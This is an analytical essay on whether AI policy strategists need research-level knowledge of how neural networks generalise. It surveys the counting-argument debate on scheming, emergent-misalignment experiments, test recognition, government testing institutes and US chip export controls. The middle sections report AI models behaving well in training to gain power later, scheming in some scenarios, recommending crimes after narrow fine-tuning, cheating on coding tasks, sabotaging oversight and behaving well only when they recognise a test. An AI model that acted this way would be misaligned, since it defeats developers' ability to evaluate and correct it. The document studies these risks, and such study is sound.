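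This objection doesn't affect the calculation. If somebody fixes the coding scheme in advance and the trained network compresses to 5,000 bits, the bound of 0.19 holds. But the bound doesn't explain why photos of frogs and trucks allow such a short solution when random labels don't. Wilson answers that real-world data tend to be compressible too. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the world that no theorem proves.

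Simon and colleagues are optimistic about the field, but they admit that understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Developers still find most of their methods by trial and error. One exception is the step size used in training, where theorists worked out how to set up networks so that the best step size for a small one is also close to the best for a much larger one. This saves developers expensive experiments. Simon and colleagues list rigorous foundations for AI safety as a goal still to be achieved.

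### New kinds of input

All the bounds above assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption, though one that the debate about simplicity does not address. When the assumption fails, a bound of 0.19 is no more reliable than one of 2.6.

Networks do sometimes perform well on new kinds of input. Wilson describes one that could estimate the angle of a face even when that angle was far from any in its training data. He also notes that language models trained to continue text can make competitive forecasts of numerical series. But developers have no general theory for predicting when this will work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, lists as an open problem how to find guarantees that match the way deployed models fail when the data changes.

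The existing exact results are for very small models. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a formula for a transformer's error when the data change in certain ways, but the transformer has only one layer, while large language models have dozens. The paper's experiments suggest that some of its insights apply more widely, but its proofs cover only the one-layer transformer.

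It can be hard to tell which inputs are new to a large language model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that huge, mixed training sets obscure where a model's ability to generalise ends. A model that learned to refuse weapons requests from English examples has probably also read a lot of Zulu. Whether a request in Zulu counts as new depends on how the model represents the two languages internally. No bound in this literature gives the probability that the model will refuse it. The same is true of a model that behaved well in every test and now has access to a company's real systems.

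## The view that strategists need research-level knowledge of generalisation

Nobody seems to have argued outright that AI strategists must be able to follow research on generalisation. The closest claims are about what researchers should study. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing can't give enough assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

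If that is right, a strategist who recommends releasing or banning such a system is relying on a view of how training generalises. A strategist who can't read the research has to take that view from someone else, and may not know how contested it is. How much this matters depends on the question, so the best way to judge the case for deeper knowledge is to look at real disputes.

### Models that hide their goals

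Many strategists worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it and it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the counting argument, the best-known reason to expect scheming.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training task. The model might do well because its goal is to get coins, to get something that nearly always comes with coins, or to get the reward itself. Those goals are all fairly specific. But the model could also have almost any long-term goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, and collect coins only so that its developers don't change that goal. Far more goals fit this last description, so the argument is that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a model with one of them.

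Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version. He notes that people build working cars even though most arrangements of car parts don't work. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step at least halved the number of goals still possible, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. He is persuaded by a version he calls "hazy", which says that many goals would lead to scheming and nobody knows which kinds of model the training process favours, so the possibility of scheming deserves real weight.

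Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% for a model somewhat better than humans, trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks. He assumes that the model pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, and he describes the number as a gut estimate.

### The reply from overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) answers with a parody of the counting argument. In the parody, a network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are "more" networks that overfit and training should produce one of them.

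Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A rule picked at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would get only about one in 20,000 of the others right. Real networks do far better, so training doesn't pick a rule at random.

This happens even though training can also reach networks that do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks scored almost perfectly in training and below 53% on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new cases right, although many of the bad networks had similar parameters.

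Belrose and Pope attribute the difference to inductive biases, the tendencies of training to produce one solution rather than another when both fit the data. They think these biases make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

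That is 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, though the two aren't quite comparable. He assumes a model with coherent goals, while Belrose and Pope doubt that future systems will have the kind of goals the argument needs. They think that talking about an AI's goals is mostly a way of summarising its behaviour.

### Answers since 2024

Evan Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters rather than behaviours, because many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a tiny network's parameters are 20 on-off switches. If a simple rule depends on only five of them, the other 15 can be in any position, so 32,768 settings produce that rule, while only one setting produces a rule that depends on all 20. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules and predicts that networks will generalise, much as Wilson's weighting by compressed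 size does.

This restores counting as a valid method but doesn't show that counting favours schemers. That depends on whether "want something, and behave well until it is safe to pursue it" is simpler for a network than "do what the developer asked". Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which might reduce a model's reward.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay have argued over a game-playing program that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. This suggests a little varied data can rule out many wrong goals. But the program was too simple to understand that it was in training, so it couldn't have schemed.

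*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a model seeking reward, a schemer, and a model with a patchwork of narrower habits could all do about equally well in training, so which one appears would depend on the inductive biases. The essay lists some biases that favour schemers and some that don't. One commenter objects that counting arguments aren't valid unless they start from what is known about those biases. The essay also describes Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, as scheming in certain situations that involve animal welfare, though rarely in general. Scheming is therefore not purely hypothetical, but one model's behaviour in a few situations can't show how often training will produce it.

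*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the dispute to an old puzzle about circles. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the line is chosen. The post accepts that counting goals is a reason to be uncertain, but argues that it makes disaster seem likelier than it has shown it to be. It also questions claims by both optimists and pessimists to know what will motivate future AI systems.

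Someone with only conceptual knowledge understands that training reinforces behaviour, whatever the motive behind it, and will probably find the counting argument persuasive. An introductory course may make it more persuasive, because the textbook warning about overfitting is close to a counting argument. To see what is wrong with the strict version of the argument, they need to know the research on why large networks generalise.

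That research also shows the limits of the reply, because the evidence that networks generalise well comes mostly from new inputs that resemble the training data, and a real chance to seize power wouldn't resemble that data. Defenders of the argument add that a schemer doesn't overfit in the usual sense, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

### Narrow training with broad effects

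Researchers can more easily study whether training on one topic changes a model's behaviour on others, because they can fine-tune a model and ask it questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. In their most important control, they presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code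 itself.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) then showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Only the models fine-tuned on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. One that was fine-tuned on incorrect answers about car maintenance told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

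Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

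Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks were an exception. They became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the model was slightly misaligned before training or slightly incoherent afterwards. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that human-written documents about villains didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but that synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did.

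### How well the finding has held up

Many studies have reproduced the basic effect, but several of the details have not held up. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open-weight model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The educational code was the control that had seemed to explain the effect, but here it produced, if anything, more misalignment than the insecure code, although a more sensitive measure still found a small difference in the expected direction.

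The quick repair is also in doubt. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Their model and data differed from OpenAI's, so this doesn't refute the result with 200 examples, but it is a good reason to ask how long those examples were.

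In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 sets of training data, using 3,202 test items instead of a few dozen. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. Two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect, which supports the basic finding. But Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested, with rival explanations based on different models and data.

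The spread may nonetheless be partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic with the rate on other topics, across five models. The two rates followed roughly this formula:

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

- *p*ᵢₙ is the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic.
- *p*ₒᵤₜ is the rate on the other topic.
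- Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2.
- α and β are the height and slope of a line fitted to each pair of topics.

Most ordinary changes to the training, such as a different learning rate, moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope, but training only certain layers of the network did change it. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose α is −1 in both cases (an invented figure). A model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would then give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

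The forecasts are less reliable for a model that wasn't used to fit the line. The line typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe answers. A model's state before the narrow fine-tuning also seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's alignment scores from its internal activity at that stage.

A strategist who knows only what fine-tuning is would expect a model trained on bad code to write bad code. After seeing the headlines, they might instead believe that any flawed data turns a model evil. A course would prompt them to ask about the control group and the number of questions. But they would have to read the later papers to learn that the famous control failed on another model, or that answer length could explain an apparently quick cure. This mostly requires patience with experimental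 detail and knowing that a follow-up exists, and little of it requires advanced mathematics.

### From tests to use

Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If the tests are a random sample of the situations in which it will be used, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it will misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of those situations. Anyone who has taken an introductory statistics course can do this calculation, and should also know that the result doesn't hold if real use differs from the tests.

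Some current models can recognise some tests, which creates a harder problem. Suppose a model recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 50 tests show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the developer doesn't know which 50 they were. With no failures in 50 tests, the same calculation can only rule out a failure rate above about 6%. Running more tests of the same kind would help much less than making the tests harder to recognise.

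A model can behave well in one setting and badly in another even when it doesn't recognise a test. *The behavioral selection model* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. Someone with conceptual knowledge could guess that this might happen, but the research shows that it does, and that a treatment meant to make a model safer can make its test results less informative.

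It also describes tests that go beyond watching for bad behaviour. In an "honest test", developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that a model seeking reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out. A model that wants influence after release will refuse because accepting could expose its motive, and a model that simply behaves well will also refuse. Refusal is therefore evidence that a model isn't seeking reward, but almost no evidence about whether it is seeking influence, which is more dangerous. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment".

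Examining a model's internal activity might help. Wang and colleagues found that activity in the toxic persona pattern sometimes revealed a problem before their test questions did. However, they identified the pattern by studying models they already knew were misaligned. Nobody has shown that a similar check would catch a capable model with a motive researchers hadn't seen before.

### When specialists disagree

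The main objection to expecting strategists to have this knowledge is that it doesn't settle the questions. Carlsmith, Belrose, Pope and Hubinger have all thought hard about how training works, and they still disagree. A strategist who spent a year on the literature might join one side and become more confident without having much more reason to be.

The best reply is that this knowledge lets strategists tell which policies depend on the disagreement. Suppose releasing a schemer would cause $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $100 million would halve the chance of this happening. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of scheming is above 2%. It is at Carlsmith's estimate of 25% but not at Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, so a strategist who recommends the safeguard has to take a side. An equally effective safeguard that costs $2 million is worth buying even at 0.1%. If the damage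 would be $1 trillion, the $100 million safeguard is also worth buying at 0.1%, and a strategist who fears losses on that scale can support it without deciding who is right about inductive biases.

The experiments on narrow training can be used in the same way. Requiring developers to test a fine-tuned model on unrelated topics makes sense whether the misalignment comes from a toxic persona or something else. But a rule letting them release a misaligned model after training it on a few hundred corrective examples depends on a result that may not hold up. Someone who had read only the 2025 papers could easily have recommended both rules.

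This reply supports a narrower requirement than research-level knowledge of generalisation as a whole, which is that strategists can follow the papers on the particular question their conclusion rests on, including the latest criticisms. Double descent and the mathematics of bounds, for example, contribute almost nothing to the dispute about emergent misalignment. Someone who argues that AI companies should stop training more capable models because the models will probably scheme needs to follow the literature on inductive biases. Someone who argues that passing a set of tests should be enough for release needs to follow the work on how behaviour differs between tests and use.

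Staff who draft a disclosure rule need less technical knowledge. Suppose the rule requires companies to publish how often their models give misaligned answers. The drafter should know that the same model can score 20% on one set of questions and 6% on another, so the rule must also cover the questions and the scoring method. A specialist could explain that in five minutes. The drafter doesn't need an opinion on how likely scheming is, because the rule would be worth having whether the chance is 25% or 0.1%.

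*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk that makes the case for more theory, uses the example of a steam boiler that exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people, to argue that engineers needed a deeper science of what they were building. They did need one to predict what would happen at pressures nobody had tried. But the parliamentary committee that investigated the explosion could still make practical recommendations, such as using wrought iron instead of cast iron, because it could tell from experience that wrought iron was the better choice.

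## The view that specialists should supply the technical knowledge

A staffer drafting a disclosure rule may need only five minutes with a specialist, but she needs one she can call. People who hold this view would rather pay for that access than teach her machine learning. Legislators already vote on drug safety and bridges without being able to run a clinical trial or calculate a load. They decide what the law should achieve and who should bear the cost, while specialists tell them what is possible and what each option would probably do.

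### Rules that ran ahead of the technology

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue for this view in *Position* by comparing government policies with what was technically possible at the time. They read the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (an American statement of principles), and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on deepfakes and similar content. Several of the rules depended on tools that didn't exist or didn't work well.

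One gap was that nobody could verify whether a company was training a large model. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. Training on twice as much text can push a model over that threshold, and someone watching the data centre from outside would struggle to tell the difference. The gap seems to remain. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but the EU still depends largely on developers to report themselves. Reuel and colleagues mention chips that count or limit their own calculations as a possible solution, but these are not generally used for this.

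The gap in testing has narrowed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with standard methods that reflect the state of the art. In 2024 there were no tests for many kinds of risk, and researchers weren't sure what some of the existing tests measured. Government bodies have since done much more testing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a public report based on two years of tests in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. But some methods are still drafts. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what people can do.

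Biden's order also called for ways to detect AI-generated content. Reuel and colleagues saw significant progress on watermarks, but said that unwatermarked content was hard to identify in any medium. Watermarks have since spread, which has reduced the problem, but people can still use open-weight models to generate content without them.

A mismatch can be deliberate, since legislators sometimes impose a duty before the technology is ready so that companies will develop it. The EU's marking rule includes a proviso about technical feasibility, which suggests that its drafters knew about the problem. A specialist can at least make sure that legislators know when they are relying on future technology.

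It is worse when officials don't realise they are missing something. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737, which regulators grounded after two crashes. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration hadn't fully understood the risks of a piece of flight-control software called MCAS, and the agency wrongly classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. The example is awkward for the fifth view because the agency already had engineers. Specialists need to know the particular system and have time to examine it. Someone with a doctorate in image recognition, for example, could easily misjudge an AI agent.

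### What specialists can't decide

Some apparently technical gaps are not technical. Under the AI Act, data for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and finance, should have "appropriate statistical properties", with attention to bias. Reuel and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted way to define fairness or build it into a system. More research is unlikely to produce one, because reasonable measures of fairness conflict.

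Suppose a bank's software approves 80% of the loan applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in each of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people would repay. The bank lends to 40 of them and to 10 of the others, so 80% of its loans to the group are good. In group B, only 20 people would repay. The bank lends to 16 of them and to 16 of the other 80, so only half of its loans are good. If the bank adjusts the software until the same share of loans is good in both groups, people who would repay will generally have a better chance of a loan in one group than in the other. A specialist can show a committee this in ten minutes, but has no special authority to decide which kind of fairness the law should require.

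Specialists can also set the wrong standard without noticing that the choice is political. A comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from the negotiations for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Engineers designing the monitoring system aimed for technical perfection, which was more assurance than the countries needed politically. According to the commenter, this delayed the talks and helped the treaty's opponents argue that its guarantees were too weak. The engineers could say what size of explosion the sensors would miss, but the governments had to decide how much that mattered.

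### Finding the specialists

Governments have trouble hiring these specialists. Reuel and colleagues cite American data published in 2017, in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government, over 65% joined companies and more than 25% stayed in academia. The boom in language models since then is unlikely to have made government more attractive. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that technical governance still had far more open roles than qualified people to fill them. AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments or think tanks do, and the gap widens with seniority.

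80,000 Hours says that people without a doctorate, who have a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning, often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. Several experts it spoke to said that one of the most useful skills is connecting technical and policy discussions. Most decision-makers are generalists, so someone has to explain to a senator's staffer, for example, why a model's weights are hard to protect from theft. 80,000 Hours has a reason to be encouraging, because it exists to steer people into such careers, but its advice fits the work involved.

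Much of that work begins after politicians have agreed on a goal. A law may require an agency to publish guidance on "evaluating" dangerous models, and then somebody has to choose the tests and decide which results should stop a release. An agency can give a contractor some technical questions, such as what a monitoring device would cost, but other questions change as people work on them. If a ministry asks how well companies could train a model across many small data centres, even a good engineer may answer the wrong question without first finding out whether the ministry is worried about cost, speed or secret training.

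### Congress's own advisers

The US Congress once had its own specialists to supply technical knowledge, in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and which began work in 1974. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) explains that before the office existed, committees overseeing research relied on expert witnesses from the executive branch, who would also spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher complained that Congress was "outmanned and outgunned".

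The office's board consisted of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party. Its panels brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed. The office set out options in its reports and left the recommendations to politicians, which is about as close as any institution has come to the division of labour described above.

The office took years to become independent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by 1977 the first director had resigned, board members had their own aides working inside the office, and a columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. The board then stepped back from hiring staff and choosing panels. In 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

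Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames conservative hostility and Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and calls for Congress to rebuild the office. *Demand is the Hard Part* also supports bringing it back but says it closed because too few members ever used it. Both explanations could be right, since an office that most members never use has few defenders when someone wants to close it.

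Two other agencies have taken over part of its work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that writes technology assessments for Congress. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions on all subjects. A 2019 review found that the two agencies still left gaps in short- and medium-term reports, consultation with members, and warning of new developments. It recommended strengthening both agencies and creating an advisory office. By 2024 the agencies had been strengthened but the advisory office had not been created, and Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman, asked colleagues to fund the old office again.

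In late October 2026 Takano and four colleagues, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill for a new Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. The bill provides no money, though supporters most recently asked for $6 million. Similar bills have failed before, and this one had about two months left to pass. A staffer with a hearing in a few days would still get her answer too late, even though two weeks is quick for a scientific assessment.

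### Government testing institutes

Advisers also need evidence from outside the companies, and several governments now test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, who monitor AI development, assess risks to national security and public safety, work on safeguards, and brief policymakers. In 2022, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* quoted an expert's estimate that the equivalent of only 8 to 15 full-time people worldwide were doing technical governance work focused on large-scale risks. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, but the field has clearly grown.

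The American counterpart has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, develops guidelines, and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the centre hired and lost a director within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to give the centre a basis in law.

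The EU's AI Office has more legal power than either institute. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which developers can't opt out of. Reuel and colleagues note that the office's first round of hiring focused on technical expertise. The AI Act also sets up a scientific panel that can alert the office to dangerous models. The panel's members must be independent of AI developers.

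### Knowing what to ask

Even with these bodies available, a non-specialist has to notice that a question is technical before asking for help. Someone who thinks of an open-weight model as ordinary software won't ask whether its safeguards will survive fine-tuning. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests this problem is real, because the office offered good advice for two decades and most members of Congress never asked for it.

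Choosing an adviser is hard too. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* says that people who know a subject find it much easier to judge a project proposal, a job candidate or the finished work. An office with no specialists is therefore badly placed to hire its first one. It might choose the most confident candidate or the one with the most famous employer.

One reply is that the office can rely on other people's judgement by having the GAO team or a university department interview the candidates, much as a hospital's managers let surgeons assess other surgeons. An advisory body can also raise subjects before anyone asks, which would address one of the gaps the 2019 review found in Congress's support. And if a panel includes people who disagree, a legislator doesn't have to decide straight away who is right. On scheming, for example, a panel could say which safeguards would be worth adopting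 whichever estimate is right.

Relying on specialists works only if the legislator knows enough to use their answer. Someone has to turn "we are worried about open models" into a question that a panel can answer, and notice if the panel has answered a different one. A non-specialist can compare rival experts without sharing their expertise, but this also takes some familiarity with the subject. So under this view, non-specialists still need conceptual knowledge, though they may well not need a three-month course.

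### Specialists who work for the companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that make them, or used to. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 in total. Lobbyists for AI companies have also been offering draft bills. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to *I Want My OTA*. A lawyer can see that "imminent" is a hard standard to meet, but only a specialist can judge whether any test before release could show that a risk was imminent. Congress shouldn't have to get that answer from the company that proposed the wording.

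The problem is less visible in technical standards. Laws often leave the details to standards bodies, which rely mainly on contributions from industry. Reuel and colleagues think this generally works when everyone wants the same thing, such as devices that connect to each other. Relying on industry is riskier when a standard determines how much safety work a developer has to pay for. Outside auditors could check the companies' claims, but there were few of them in 2024.

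The usual reply is to rely on public bodies. This helps, because their staff don't lose money if a test goes badly for a company, but public bodies depend on industry too. Former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind help to run the British institute, which also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. NIST (2025) called the American centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published a benchmark, through a partnership with the centre, to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). None of this shows that the results are biased. People who have trained large models know where to look for faults, and a testing institute that refused to hire them would probably run worse tests.

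A public body also needs independence from the government that pays for it. CAISSI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. Critics fear the government could change or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The British institute has eight times CAISSI's budget but is also part of the government. The Office of Technology Assessment was better protected because it answered to both parties and its board had given up control over hiring.

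The proposed office would face a similar difficulty. Engineers on leave for a year would bring current knowledge, but some would expect to return to companies affected by their advice. Congress could publish their financial interests and keep them off questions that directly affect their employers. Because only a few companies train the most advanced models, keeping them off those questions might sometimes exclude the person who knows the answer. The office could still question that person as a witness and have someone else write the advice.

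## What technical gaps have cost in law and regulation

People who want more technical staff in government often point to rules that failed. 80,000 Hours begins its case with the US limits on chip exports, which Nvidia got around within months by changing one specification. If a lack of technical knowledge causes many failures like this, governments should spend a lot more on specialists and training.

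A failed rule doesn't show that its drafters were ignorant, though. They may have known about the flaw and accepted it because they were in a hurry, companies had lobbied them, or a stricter rule would have affected products they wanted to leave alone. To blame ignorance, someone has to show that the drafters lacked a fact other people already had, and that knowing it would have led them to write a better rule. Even when ignorance explains how a flaw got into a rule, it doesn't explain why officials left it there for a year after discovering it.

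### The altered chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to require a licence for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. It would normally refuse to grant one. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it reached both of these limits:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
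- It had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The government evidently set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

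A month later, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese computer sellers were advertising a chip called the A800. It was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its processing speed unchanged. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* carried Nvidia's statement that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia later did much the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800.

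Slower links between chips slow training, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. But the slowdown is small if the chips spend most of their time calculating. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds of calculation and two seconds of exchange at 600 gigabytes a second. At 400 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes three seconds, so the step takes 13 seconds instead of 12, about 8% longer. Engineers can recover part of that time by having the chips calculate while they exchange data.

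The fullest account of how this happened is *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It relies on unnamed officials and industry sources, who say the drafters expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. The drafters knew Nvidia might design a new chip that stayed under one of the two limits, but they thought this would take years.

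The US officials who wrote the chip export controls didn't realise that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Manufacturing often leaves small defects, so designers include electrical fuses that let the company switch off a faulty part and sell the rest of the chip. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on working A100s to slow down the links between chips. The H800 also needed a little redesign.

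This is good evidence of ignorance because we know which fact the officials were missing and what they believed instead. According to CSIS, nearly the whole industry designs chips to tolerate defects, so plenty of people could have told them. The drafters needed someone who knew how companies make and sell chips. A course in deep learning wouldn't have helped, nor would reading about generalisation or trying every new chatbot.

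The drafters chose to use two limits deliberately, however. EIS's *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) quotes an earlier CSIS explanation that the government wanted to restrict only chips that companies connect in data centres. A limit on processing speed alone might also have caught chips for other uses, such as video games. The drafters' aim was sensible, but they limited a specification that Nvidia could change cheaply.

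BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the revised rule, says that the bureau consulted its technical advisory committees in 2022 but had to act quickly for national security reasons. The bureau knew that the original rule might have unintended effects, so it asked for public comments when it put the rule into force, including on whether to restrict a broader range of chips. Haste therefore explains part of the mistake. An adviser would also have had to think of the fuses without being asked, and the people most likely to do so worked for companies that wanted to keep selling to China.

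### Ten months of knowing

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says the officials learned of their mistake within a month of the rule, and former officials told CSIS that the mistake was clear inside the government by December 2022. BIS published the revised rule in October 2023.

Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to 31 October 2023, though this includes chips that customers seldom use for AI. If the sales were spread evenly over the year, about $7.5 billion came after December 2022, when officials already knew about the flaw. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s. Greater knowledge in October 2022 would have prevented most of these sales only by avoiding the flaw in the first place. Once the flaw existed, officials who understood it still had to agree on a replacement, and BIS had to answer comments on 78 topics.

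Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later warned companies against redesigning chips to get under a limit. The government had taken a year to control such chips the first time, but CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes her as saying of any new one, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

The revised rule dropped the limit on link speed. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more and had a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added the density test so that nobody could get the same power by buying a larger number of small chips. Lewis recalls in *H200* that buyers could get round the American limits of the 1990s by combining chips, so someone who knew that history could have suggested the density test a year earlier.

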